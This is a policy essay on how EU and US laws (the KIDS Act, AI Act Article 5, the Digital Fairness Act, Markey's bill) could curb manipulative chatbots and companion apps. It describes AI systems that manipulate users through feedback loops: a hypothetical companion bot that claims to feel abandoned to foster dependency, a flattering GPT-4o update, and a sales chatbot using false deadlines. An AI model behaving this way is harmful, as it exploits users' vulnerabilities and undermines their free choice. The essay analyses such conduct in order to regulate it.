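When a chatbot recalls yesterday's conversation, the software around the language model has usually stored a summary or the transcript, found the relevant part and added it to the text the model receives. If the software adds nothing, the model starts afresh. A ban on memory can therefore remove the sensor for the slower inner loop without changing the model.

Negreiro and Anaç (May 2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act would start to provide one. It would impose the same duties on companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use.

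One of these duties would require providers to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a hypothetical companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and encourages them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. Over several months, the child may come to rely on the companion at the expense of other people.

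The word "likely" means that a regulator would not have to wait for a child to become dependent. But the provider would have to predict when ordinary attachment becomes dependency, which may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old. Roeingh points out that steady empathy and agreement can be enough to make a bot seem like a friend, even if it never calls itself one. Training can produce that behaviour, but Article 14 does not expressly address training. If a companion learned from millions of ratings that children like being told they were missed, the rule would apply to the resulting behaviour but might not stop the outer loop.

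The memory rule is more concrete. By default, a chatbot could not use information or analysis from a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations. The reason, according to the proposal's preamble, is that persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. Under this rule, a companion chatbot could still comfort a child who mentioned feeling lonely, but it could not bring up that loneliness the next day.

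A chatbot that forgets earlier conversations can also endanger a child. If a girl says on Monday that she is thinking about suicide and asks on Tuesday how many tablets are in a packet, the question looks harmless unless the chatbot remembers what she said on Monday. Article 14 allows for this by making an exception where reuse is necessary for safety. But to apply the exception, the provider has to examine every child's conversations for signs of danger and keep the relevant parts, because it can't know in advance what will matter later. The exception therefore preserves some of the monitoring that the rule is meant to reduce. A provider could limit the harm by storing a self-harm warning separately from other data and letting the system use it only to offer help.

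The rule would have other drawbacks. If a tutoring chatbot counts as a general conversational chatbot, it would by default forget which verbs a 14-year-old got wrong last week. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the design duties apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. An adult who had not passed an age check could therefore face the same memory limits.

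There is some evidence that AI companions deserve closer attention than other chatbots, though it does not show that memory is the cause. Tech Policy Press' *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among users of AI companions, 59 per cent felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45 per cent among users of general-purpose AI. Half of the regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38 per cent of everyone surveyed. This may be because unhappy children are more likely to seek out a companion.

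The survey also casts doubt on another part of Article 14, which would have parents enable and control younger children's access. Only 32 per cent of the 1,138 parents surveyed felt they had enough support to help their children with generative AI, and 42 per cent said they got none.

A rule about earlier interactions also depends on when an interaction ends. Many chatbots let users return to the same thread for months, and a provider could argue that the whole thread is one conversation. U.S. Congress' *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in March 2026, would have the FTC define a session and set a maximum age for the data a chatbot may use within it. When answering a user known to be a minor, a chatbot could then use only personal data that was both recent and from the current session.

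Markey's bill goes further than the European proposal in several ways. It would forbid companies to train models on minors' personal data, except to identify or address risks of harm, which would cut off much of the outer loop. It would also ban profiling, defined as processing data to detect and classify a user's "personality and behavioral characteristics". That ban has no exception for the current session, so a chatbot could breach it by detecting during a single chat that a teenager gave in to flattery, even if it stored nothing afterwards. Markey's summary, *Youth AI Privacy Act*, presents such restrictions as a way to change the financial incentives that lead companies to train chatbots for extreme emotional attachment.

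The bill is less clear about safety. Its limit on using older data to shape a reply has no safety exception, but a separate section lets companies process what minors type to address identified risks. A company could use a minor's disclosure from Monday in a reply on Tuesday only if the second provision overrode the first. The bill also applies only when a company knows, or ought to know from the facts, that a user is a minor, and it does not require age checks. The memory limit therefore doesn't affect adults, but it also doesn't protect children whose age the company has no reason to notice.

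### Keeping behavioural science out of training data

Skladany, a law professor, proposes that lawmakers cut off a different kind of data by prohibiting AI developers from training models on research in behavioural economics and neuroscience. The ban would include work on loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain), anchoring (the influence of the first number people hear on their later judgements), and how rewards and time pressure affect decisions. He calls these restrictions "datarails", by analogy with the guardrails that limit what a model may output.

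His main argument is that output rules always lag behind, because a developer can't anticipate every trick for getting round a guardrail, and manipulation that builds up gradually over many conversations is hard to flag. Reviewing a dataset before training should be easier. He suggests enforcing the rule by having companies document how they excluded the material and hand over random samples of their training data for inspection. Governments could also try to extract the forbidden knowledge from finished models, and pay outside hackers who succeed. Medical, public health and educational tools could have exceptions, with educational systems kept off the internet and isolated from other AI programs.

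Skladany acknowledges that a model might discover human weaknesses on its own from the way people communicate, but regards this as a future possibility that should not stop lawmakers from acting now. Control loops have already done this in a modest form with Meta's ad-writing model and the flattering GPT-4o, neither of which needed texts on persuasion to do it. If a loop tries a false deadline and sales rise, it has learned something about time pressure, whether or not its model was trained on the research.

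Filtering would also be harder than removing journals, because novels, sales manuals, advertisements and divorce forums all contain examples of people exploiting fear, guilt and greed. Skladany cites Chinese censorship as proof that a country can remove whole concepts from what people read, but removing discussion of an event is a narrower task than removing everything that reveals how people make decisions. A model without this knowledge would also be worse at some useful jobs, such as explaining to a shopper why a countdown timer makes a price look attractive.

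The proposal might make a model somewhat less skilled at manipulation before it interacts with any users. It would do little once the model starts receiving feedback, because the feedback supplies the information missing from the training data.

### What text and clicks still reveal

Clicks can reveal much of what the stricter privacy rules protect. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict personal traits. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which about 85 per cent of the time. It needed no brain scan or camera, and few of the likes were obviously about politics.

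Text gives a chatbot even more direct information. In the earlier mattress example, the right message sells to 30 per cent of shoppers and the wrong one to 10 per cent. If *p* is the chance that the chatbot identifies a shopper's worry correctly, the share of shoppers who buy is

0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.2*p*.

With guesswork, *p* is 0.5 and 20 per cent of shoppers buy. Suppose the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time from typed replies alone, and 95 per cent of the time if it can also see the shopper's face. Sales are then 28 per cent without the camera and 29 per cent with it. A ban on the camera would lower sales by one percentage point, leaving them eight points higher than with guesswork. These accuracy figures are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever people say what they want.

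Removing the chatbot's memory would not change the result either, because the whole loop can run within one conversation. In a European Policy Centre paper on AI companions, Goutbeek (2026) argues that existing EU regulation is insufficient and looks to the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, for new rules.

A chatbot has to read what users type, so the law can only limit what else the chatbot does with their words. Markey's ban on profiling tries to separate reading a message from using it to classify its writer. When a shopper types that a mattress is too expensive, the chatbot may need that message to find a cheaper mattress, but it can also use the message to judge whether the shopper would give in to a discount that ends tonight.

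## Banning harmful hidden influence: subliminal advertising and the EU AI Act

A legislature can also regulate a system's effects on people instead of the feedback loop or its data. Under this approach, persuasion is legal whether it comes from a leaflet, a salesperson or a chatbot, unless it bypasses someone's judgement and harms them. The EU's AI Act works this way. Its drafters started from a much older and narrower rule, the ban on subliminal advertising, which uses messages that people cannot consciously perceive.

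### Messages too brief to see

In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had raised sales at a New Jersey cinema by flashing "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen during a film. Each message supposedly lasted 1/3000 of a second, about 1/125 as long as a single frame of film. He claimed that popcorn sales had risen by more than half. He never released his data, and in 1962 he admitted to the trade magazine Advertising Age that he had collected too little to mean anything.

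Legislators and regulators banned subliminal advertising anyway, without requiring proof that a message hurt anybody. Britain's Television Act 1964 barred commercial television from using very brief images, or any other device, to influence viewers without their being fully aware of it. The Communications Act 2003 keeps a similar rule for television and radio. In the United States, after a television advertisement for a children's game flashed the words "Get it", the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, declared in 1974 that subliminal messages were contrary to the public interest whether or not they worked, because they were intended to deceive. In the EU, Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* (2025).

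Regulators have rarely enforced rules against subliminal advertising. FCC staff admonished a Dallas radio station in 1987 for broadcasting hidden anti-smoking messages. In 2000, a Republican television advertisement attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan showed the word "RATS" for about a thirtieth of a second. The FCC closed its inquiry without penalising any station.

Subliminal advertising also hardly works. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) defines a subliminal stimulus as one strong enough to affect a person's behaviour (above the "objective threshold") but too weak for the person to become aware of it (below the "subjective threshold"). According to the paper's review, the effects of such stimuli are much weaker than popular accounts suggest, tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and seem to trigger an action only in people who already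 intend to take it.

In a 2006 experiment that fits this description, the psychologists Karremans, Stroebe and Claus flashed the name of an iced tea at volunteers, who became more likely to choose that brand, but only if they were already thirsty. In 1991, Greenwald and colleagues tested self-help tapes with hidden messages, secretly swapping the labels on some of the memory and self-esteem tapes. Neither kind worked, but many listeners believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

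Bermúdez and colleagues describe a more promising result from a driving study that used something close to a control loop. Sensors recorded a car's energy use, and the seat and seatbelt conveyed it to the driver through faint vibrations. Drivers drove more economically, including those who reported not noticing the vibrations.

Bans on subliminal images are easy to check. At 25 frames a second, an hour of television contains 90,000 frames, and a program can flag any frame that does not match its neighbours. But regulators can still disagree about whether a flagged frame is subliminal, because a tired viewer may miss a flash that an alert one sees. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a message is arguably no longer subliminal once somebody has consciously noticed it. One of her examples is a KFC commercial with a dollar bill in the lettuce of a chicken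 burger, which viewers could see if they looked in the right place.

The bigger problem is that these bans catch very little that matters. Cohen borrows a distinction from the philosopher Radim Bělohrad between the content of a message and the intent behind it. A subliminal "Drink Coca-Cola" message hides both. A tobacco company that pays influencers to feature its products in their posts hides only the intent, which Bělohrad considers enough to make it manipulation. The mattress chatbot also hides only its intent if nobody tells the shopper that it is working towards a sale. The shopper can read every word it writes, so a search for hidden messages would find nothing.

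### What Article 5 prohibits

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, also focused on hidden content. It would have banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques, or exploited the age or disability of a specific group, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament then had manipulative and deceptive techniques added to the ban.

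In the final text, Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies from supplying or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
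5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation so as to materially distort their behaviour. Again, the distortion must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. The provision does not mention techniques or informed decisions.

In February 2025, the European Commission published its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explain how it interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

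Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Violations could lead to fines from 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* (2025). But the Act's rules on enforcing the bans did not apply until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) knew of no announced enforcement action.

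The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A start-up that makes a companion app and turns over €10 million a year therefore risks at most €700,000. If regulators catch one such app in ten, the expected fine is at most €70,000, which deters the company only if the practice earns it less than that.

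*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, describes an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added further prohibitions without weakening these two. According to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), the new prohibitions were due to apply from 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission had concluded that the existing bans did not cover such systems, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) cover only harm that results from a system changing what somebody did.

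### Six months with a companion bot

A hypothetical case shows how much an authority would have to prove. A 30-year-old man moves to a new city for work, knows nobody there and installs a companion app. The developer has trained the app's model to maximise the share of users who return the next day (an outer loop). The app also remembers what has kept him talking (an inner loop).

In the first month he chats for 20 minutes a day. By the third month the bot has learned that he stays longer when it claims to feel abandoned, and it says so whenever he mentions going out. By the sixth month he chats for four hours a day, ignores his colleagues' invitations and sleeps badly, and a doctor diagnoses depression. Nobody at the company planned this, and the app has always been labelled as an AI.

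The ban covers supplying or using an AI system, and the company clearly supplies one. The Act exempts research and testing before release, so a developer may try out manipulative techniques in the laboratory, but the exemption does not cover a product the public is using.

**Technique.** The company would argue that it did nothing "purposefully" manipulative. The European Commission reads that word broadly, covering any technique that is designed to undermine free choice or objectively aims to do so, even if no human intended it. Its guidelines mention models that learn manipulation from their training data, or because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards it. The flattering GPT-4o update might therefore have met this condition.

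The same guidelines help the company somewhat by excluding manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions, and by advising a narrow interpretation of the bans because the fines are so high. A court might also decide that "purposefully" requires human intent.

The authority could argue instead that the bot's claim to feel abandoned was deceptive. The company would then point to the label in its defence. The European Commission considers that a label reduces the risk of deception but does not always remove it. Krook (2025) is more sceptical in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, citing growing evidence that labels can deepen a user's trust in the system.

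**Objective or effect.** The authority does not need to prove that anyone planned the man's dependence, because a distorting effect is enough. A rise from 20 minutes to four hours a day is more than a minor change. But the European Commission's guidelines borrow a test from consumer law, which asks how an average member of the targeted group would react. That test suits a fixed message such as a poster better than a control loop that adapts to each user. The average user might ignore a bot that claims to feel abandoned, but the bot would then have tried something else on them. The guidelines allow for this by letting authorities examine the effect on a specific individual when the manipulation is highly tailored.

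Article 5(1)(a) refers to an impaired decision, one that the person would not otherwise have taken. That fits a purchase or an investment well, but this man took about 180 small decisions, one each evening, to stay in and chat. The company can reply that he knew what the app was, enjoyed it and could have deleted it at any time.

His best answer is that he did not make an informed decision. For the European Commission, an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's own behaviour, and he did not know that the bot had learned which words kept him at home. But a court that considered each evening separately could find 180 trivial choices. Krook sees a similar weakness in the Act, which he thinks is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up through seemingly insignificant conversations over weeks, months or years.

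**Significant harm** may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, includes harms that accumulate over time, so the authority may count the harm from all six months together. Under the guidelines, it should also consider how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the person was. The man's depression would probably qualify, but the outcome would be much less certain if he had lost only his evenings and his friends.

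The European Commission's example of an unlawful companion app makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour or danger to others. Its example of a lawful one has a humanlike design that makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Neither example gives much guidance on an app that makes users dependent without making them suicidal. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report from the European consumer organisation, recommends that the Act clearly recognise the psychological damage of dependency and emotional manipulation, without also requiring physical harm. The current wording already allows for this, but the Commission's examples show why BEUC might want it stated explicitly.

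The number of victims is relevant to whether a harm is significant, but the guidelines also require a significant effect on each individual, so small harms to many people are not enough. The ban might therefore not cover an app that made a million users lose half an hour's sleep a night.

The case would most likely fail on causation. The authority must show a plausible link from the technique to the man's behaviour and from his behaviour to the depression. But he was also alone in a new city, and loneliness can lead people both to companion apps and to depression. Recital 29 makes allowance for factors outside the system that the provider could not reasonably foresee, and the guidelines give the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life. Cohen expected the similar causal test in the 2021 draft to be a significant hurdle because deep learning systems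 are so hard to explain.

Better explanations would not remove the difficulty. Suppose that a share *p*₀ of people like this man would become depressed within six months without the bot's tactics, and a larger share *p*₁ do so with them. If the tactics only ever add cases, the chance that they caused any one user's depression is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

If *p*₀ is 3 per cent and *p*₁ is 4 per cent, then 4,000 of every 100,000 users become depressed, and 1,000 of them would have stayed well without the tactics. The chance that the tactics caused the depression of the man in this case is therefore 25 per cent. A court that asked whether the bot had probably caused his depression would have to answer no, even though the bot had made 1,000 people ill.

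An authority could avoid that question. The Act also prohibits systems that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so the authority could bring its case against the product and rely on the 1,000 extra cases of harm. It would need to know how users fare with and without the tactics, which the company may never have measured. The company could also argue that an extra risk of one in a hundred is not "reasonably likely" for any one person, although harm to somebody among 100,000 users is almost certain. Article 5(1)(a) does not specify whether the likelihood should be judged for each person or across all users.

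A company might also avoid the ban by taking precautions. The European Commission asks whether a provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. A developer could add break reminders and a helpline link, argue that these were appropriate measures, and still train its model on whether users return the next day.

### Why loneliness does not count

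Article 5(1)(b) looks more promising for this user, because the authority would not have to prove that he was unable to make an informed decision. But it protects only people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The European Commission expressly excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, so the man, who is lonely but employed, is not covered. Temporary unemployment can count, so he might have been protected if he had moved after losing his job and the bot had exploited his worries about money.

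A user's long-term mental illness might count as a disability if he had it before he installed the app and the bot made use of it. Depression that the bot caused would not count, because he did not have it beforehand.

The case would be much stronger if the user were 14. The European Commission's guidelines describe an AI system that simulates human emotional responses and fosters unhealthy attachment in children, to the point of anxiety and dependency. They also describe a game that analyses each child's behaviour and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. Both are control loops, and the Commission treats both as exploiting children's vulnerabilities. Authorities may still need time to learn the difference between the two bans. The Bundesnetzagentur's summary lists a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique as a condition of both, although Article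 5(1)(b) doesn't require one.

Cohen criticised the 2021 draft for treating vulnerability as a trait of groups, when machine learning can find a weakness specific to one person. The final text added social and economic situations but still defined vulnerability by group. This man could not bear to let somebody down, which is a weakness no list of groups will cover.

Article 5(1)(a) can still cover such a weakness if the authority proves the ban's other elements. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission accepted that AI companions might fall under either ban if they manipulate users or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. It proposed no change for them but promised to monitor them closely and collect more evidence. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to amend the list of prohibited practices, partly because nobody yet had experience applying it.

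### Does lawful persuasion need a harm threshold?

Most early criticism of Article 5 concerned the word "subliminal". Bermúdez and colleagues listed practices that a narrow reading of the word would not cover. Uber has discouraged drivers from logging off by telling them they were close to an arbitrary earnings target, such as $6 short of $40. In an experiment on Facebook, advertisements matched to people's predicted personalities led to 50 per cent more purchases than untargeted ones, though other researchers have questioned the experiment's method.

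The final text could treat practices like these as manipulative techniques. It would probably still not ban them, because a driver who works another 20 minutes and a shopper who buys an extra lipstick have not suffered significant harm. Parliament answered much of the early criticism by widening the list of techniques, and the harm threshold is now the main reason the ban is narrow.

In one example from the guidelines, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This closely resembles the control loop Rosenberg describes. The European Commission says it manipulates consumers to their detriment, but Article 5(1)(a) prohibits it only if it causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

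The case for the threshold is that it protects ordinary persuasion. A charity's appeal, a doctor's warning and an honest message about monthly payments all aim to change what people do, and may play on emotion. Under *Recital 29*, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Without the threshold, a company might be fined 7 per cent of its turnover because an official objected to its chatbot's tone.

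That argument is weaker than it looks, because the European Commission already distinguishes persuasion from manipulation without referring to significant harm. It says that persuaders are open about their aims, give accurate information and leave people able to weigh it up, while manipulation is usually covert. A law without the harm condition could therefore, in principle, still allow honest persuasion, but it would also ban trivial manipulation.

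The harm threshold is useful because "manipulative" is vague. Broadcasting law can do without proof of harm because an inspector can find a hidden frame and show it to a court, which nobody can do with an impaired decision. If legislators want a ban without a harm test, they will need to describe the forbidden technique about as precisely as a hidden frame and accept that companies will use techniques outside the description.

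Other laws cover some of the manipulation that falls below the threshold. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction, not that it causes significant harm. If the mattress chatbot falsely claims that a discount ends tonight, the company can break consumer law even though the shopper loses only €40.

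The directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not apply to a loop that a campaign used to steer votes. Article 5(1)(a) could apply, but a manipulated voter may suffer no physical, psychological or financial harm. Cohen raised this objection to the 2021 draft, pointing out that widespread voter manipulation may damage democratic institutions without injuring any individual. Under the guidelines, broader harm to society can compound harm to individuals but is not a substitute for it. This gap is awkward because Rosenberg regards propaganda as a greater danger than upselling.

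Cohen's deeper disagreement is about why manipulation is wrong. She thinks covert influence is objectionable even when it benefits people, because it denies them the chance to consider whether they share the manipulator's aim, though she accepts there may be exceptions. A 2023 draft of Article 5, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), exempted approved therapeutic purposes from the ban on subliminal techniques. The final Act deals with medical treatment in its preamble, which gives explicit consent as an example of the applicable standards.

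The European Commission goes further in one of its examples of lawful systems, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer its users away from smoking. The Commission considers the chatbot lawful because temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the users' health improves. The example does not mention whether the users asked for help with smoking, and so chose the target themselves, or whether they agreed to subliminal techniques. The Commission's argument about harm would be the same if they had done neither.

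## Banning named design features: dark patterns and addictive design

Consumer law has more practice than AI law at precisely describing a banned technique. Suppose an inspector opens the mattress company's website and finds a ten-minute countdown to the end of a discount. When she reloads the page, the countdown starts again from ten. She can prove the deadline is false with two screenshots, without the company's training data, a psychologist or a shopper who was harmed.

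The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make. EU texts also use the term "deceptive design". Some regulators and campaigners want to deal with AI feedback loops as they do dark patterns, by listing the designs the loops rely on and banning each one. Recent proposals cover not only tricks that make people pay but also features that keep them online, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Some critics, however, deny that "addictive design" is a real category.

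### Intent, effect or mere presence

The rules already in force differ in what a regulator has to prove. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has some of the broadest wording. Article 25 bans platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the preamble, a design can do this "either on purpose or in effect", so the regulator does not have to prove intent.

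Exceptions greatly narrow this ban. Article 25 covers only online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public, and small companies are exempt. A shop that sells its own mattresses is not a platform, and an app in which each user chats privately with a bot probably isn't one either. The article also doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers. The directive governs most tricks for selling things, and the GDPR governs most tricks for getting consent to use data. That leaves designs such as a confusing form for reporting illegal posts.

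According to *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the directive covers dark patterns through its rules on misleading practices, its rules on aggressive practices and a blacklist in Annex I. The general test is whether a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, and it does not require intent. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice found that a cable company had misled a customer by giving him the wrong end date for a billing period, even though it was a mistake and affected only him. For practices in Annex I, the authority does not have to show a likely effect either, because they are unfair in all circumstances. False claims that an offer is about to end have been on that list since 2005, so the inspector's screenshots would probably be enough to prove a breach.

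California's privacy law defines a dark pattern by its effect, as an interface that substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The state's regulations treat intent as one factor among several. A company that did not mean to impair anyone's choice can still be at fault if it learns of the effect and leaves the design in place. This rule would suit control loops well, because a company can learn from its own A/B tests that an interface has an effect nobody planned. But the definition applies only to privacy choices, and its main consequence is that agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent.

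Across the United States, the FTC relies mainly on a 1914 statute that has prohibited unfair or deceptive practices since 1938. A design is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Neither test requires intent. Since 1980, the FTC's policy has been that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The app that deprived a million users of half an hour's sleep a night might therefore interest the FTC more than an AI Act regulator, though the FTC would still have to show that users could not reasonably have stopped using it. A separate statute on online subscriptions has more specific requirements, which are clear terms, informed consent before any charge, and a simple way to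 cancel. The FTC has used these powers to obtain large settlements from Epic Games and Amazon.

India has come closest to a list of banned design features. Its Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines in November 2023 that name 13 dark patterns, including false urgency, subscription traps and nagging. A platform that engages in a listed practice counts as using a dark pattern, although the general definition seems to require intent because it refers to designs meant to mislead or trick users. The authority describes the entries and their examples as guidance, since different facts may call for different interpretations, which weakens the rule somewhat.

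One of the Indian entries, confirm shaming, covers using guilt or fear to make someone buy a product or keep a subscription. The companion bot that claimed to feel abandoned whenever its user mentioned going out did something similar. However, that user was spending his evenings on the app, and the entry doesn't cover guilt that only keeps a user chatting.

| Rule | What counts | False countdown in a web shop | Companion bot that claims to feel abandoned |
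|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Purpose or effect | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| EU unfair-practices directive, general rules | Likely effect on a consumer's decision | Covered | Possibly covered |
| EU unfair-practices directive, blacklist | Presence | Covered | Not listed |
| California privacy law | Effect, with intent as a factor | Not covered | Covered only if it secures consent to use data |
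| FTC's general powers | Likely deception, or actual or likely injury | Covered | Possibly covered |
| India's 2023 guidelines | Presence of a listed practice | Covered | Covered only if guilt leads to a purchase or subscription |

Companies and campaigners draw opposite conclusions from this overlap. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European Commission that existing EU law already addresses these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, a commentary from the think tank EPC. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), accepts that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already. But she says regulators have had to establish unfairness through a complex legal assessment each time, and the practices have spread anyway. She argues that a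 list of banned practices would let regulators act faster, even where it forbids nothing new.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (COM(2026) 1100) on 11 November 2026. It would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The proposal keeps the old rules and adds a chapter on digital practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council have not yet taken positions on it.

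Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares this with Article 25 of the DSA, which has similar wording. Article 10 would apply more widely, to every trader with an online interface, including mattress shops and companion apps. Because the test is "likely", an authority would not have to prove intent or identify a victim. Unlike the AI Act, the article has no threshold of significant harm.

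A new part of Annex I would list ten deceptive designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. A leaked draft also covered free trials that quietly turn into paid subscriptions, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that false claims that a product is almost sold out would also be illegal.

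Even some of these designs cannot be detected from outside the company. An inspector can catch a false countdown by reloading the page, but she needs stock records to check a claim that only two mattresses remain. She also needs company records to check whether a notification that "someone viewed your profile" is true. A list of banned designs establishes what is illegal, but the authority must still obtain the company's data to find such violations.

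The European Commission could add or change entries on the digital list through delegated acts. These are rules that the Commission adopts itself under a power the law gives it, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council. At present, only the legislature can amend the blacklist. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only non-essential parts of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether a new outright ban can be non-essential. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

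Two further provisions would make the new chapter harder to evade. Any breach of its obligations would count as an unfair practice, without a separate inquiry into how the average consumer would react. Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter. For example, a company required to offer an off switch could not hide it six menus down.

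The Commission's proposal omits a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, a measure that bore directly on control loops. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included this ban. The proposal instead bans advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses sensitive categories of data such as health. An advertiser could therefore still target an adult who had just shown signs of panic about money, unless the general rules on unfairness prevented it.

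Those general rules would at least recognise more kinds of vulnerability. The directive's test refers to infirmity, age or credulity, and the new one adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Loneliness might qualify if it is severe enough, although the guidelines on the AI Act exclude it.

### Why addictive features get an off switch

In August 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reported finding no legal definition of addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to include the term in their operative provisions. Article 14 of the KIDS Act covers chatbots that minors use.

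Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (counters that reset if a user misses a day) and certain interactions with AI, including AI that simulates a relationship. As with deceptive designs, the Commission could update the rule by delegated act.

Consumer law can cover these features only if using them involves a commercial decision, but someone who watches another free video buys nothing. The proposal deals with this by defining continued use of a service as a "transactional decision". Sibony and colleagues say this consolidates an interpretation that had already emerged under the directive. The definition would remove one difficulty with the companion bot, because consumer law would protect the man's decision each evening to stay in and chat.

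The remedy is mild, however. For the most part, companies would only have to let users turn these features off, and they could leave autoplay on by default.

The EU considered stricter rules for a long time. Parliament asked for legislation against addictive design in December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. In early 2025 Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, who headed the Commission's consumer law unit, told a conference that turning such features off was "a real possibility". The measures then under consideration included disabling the features by default and banning particularly harmful ones aimed at children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*.

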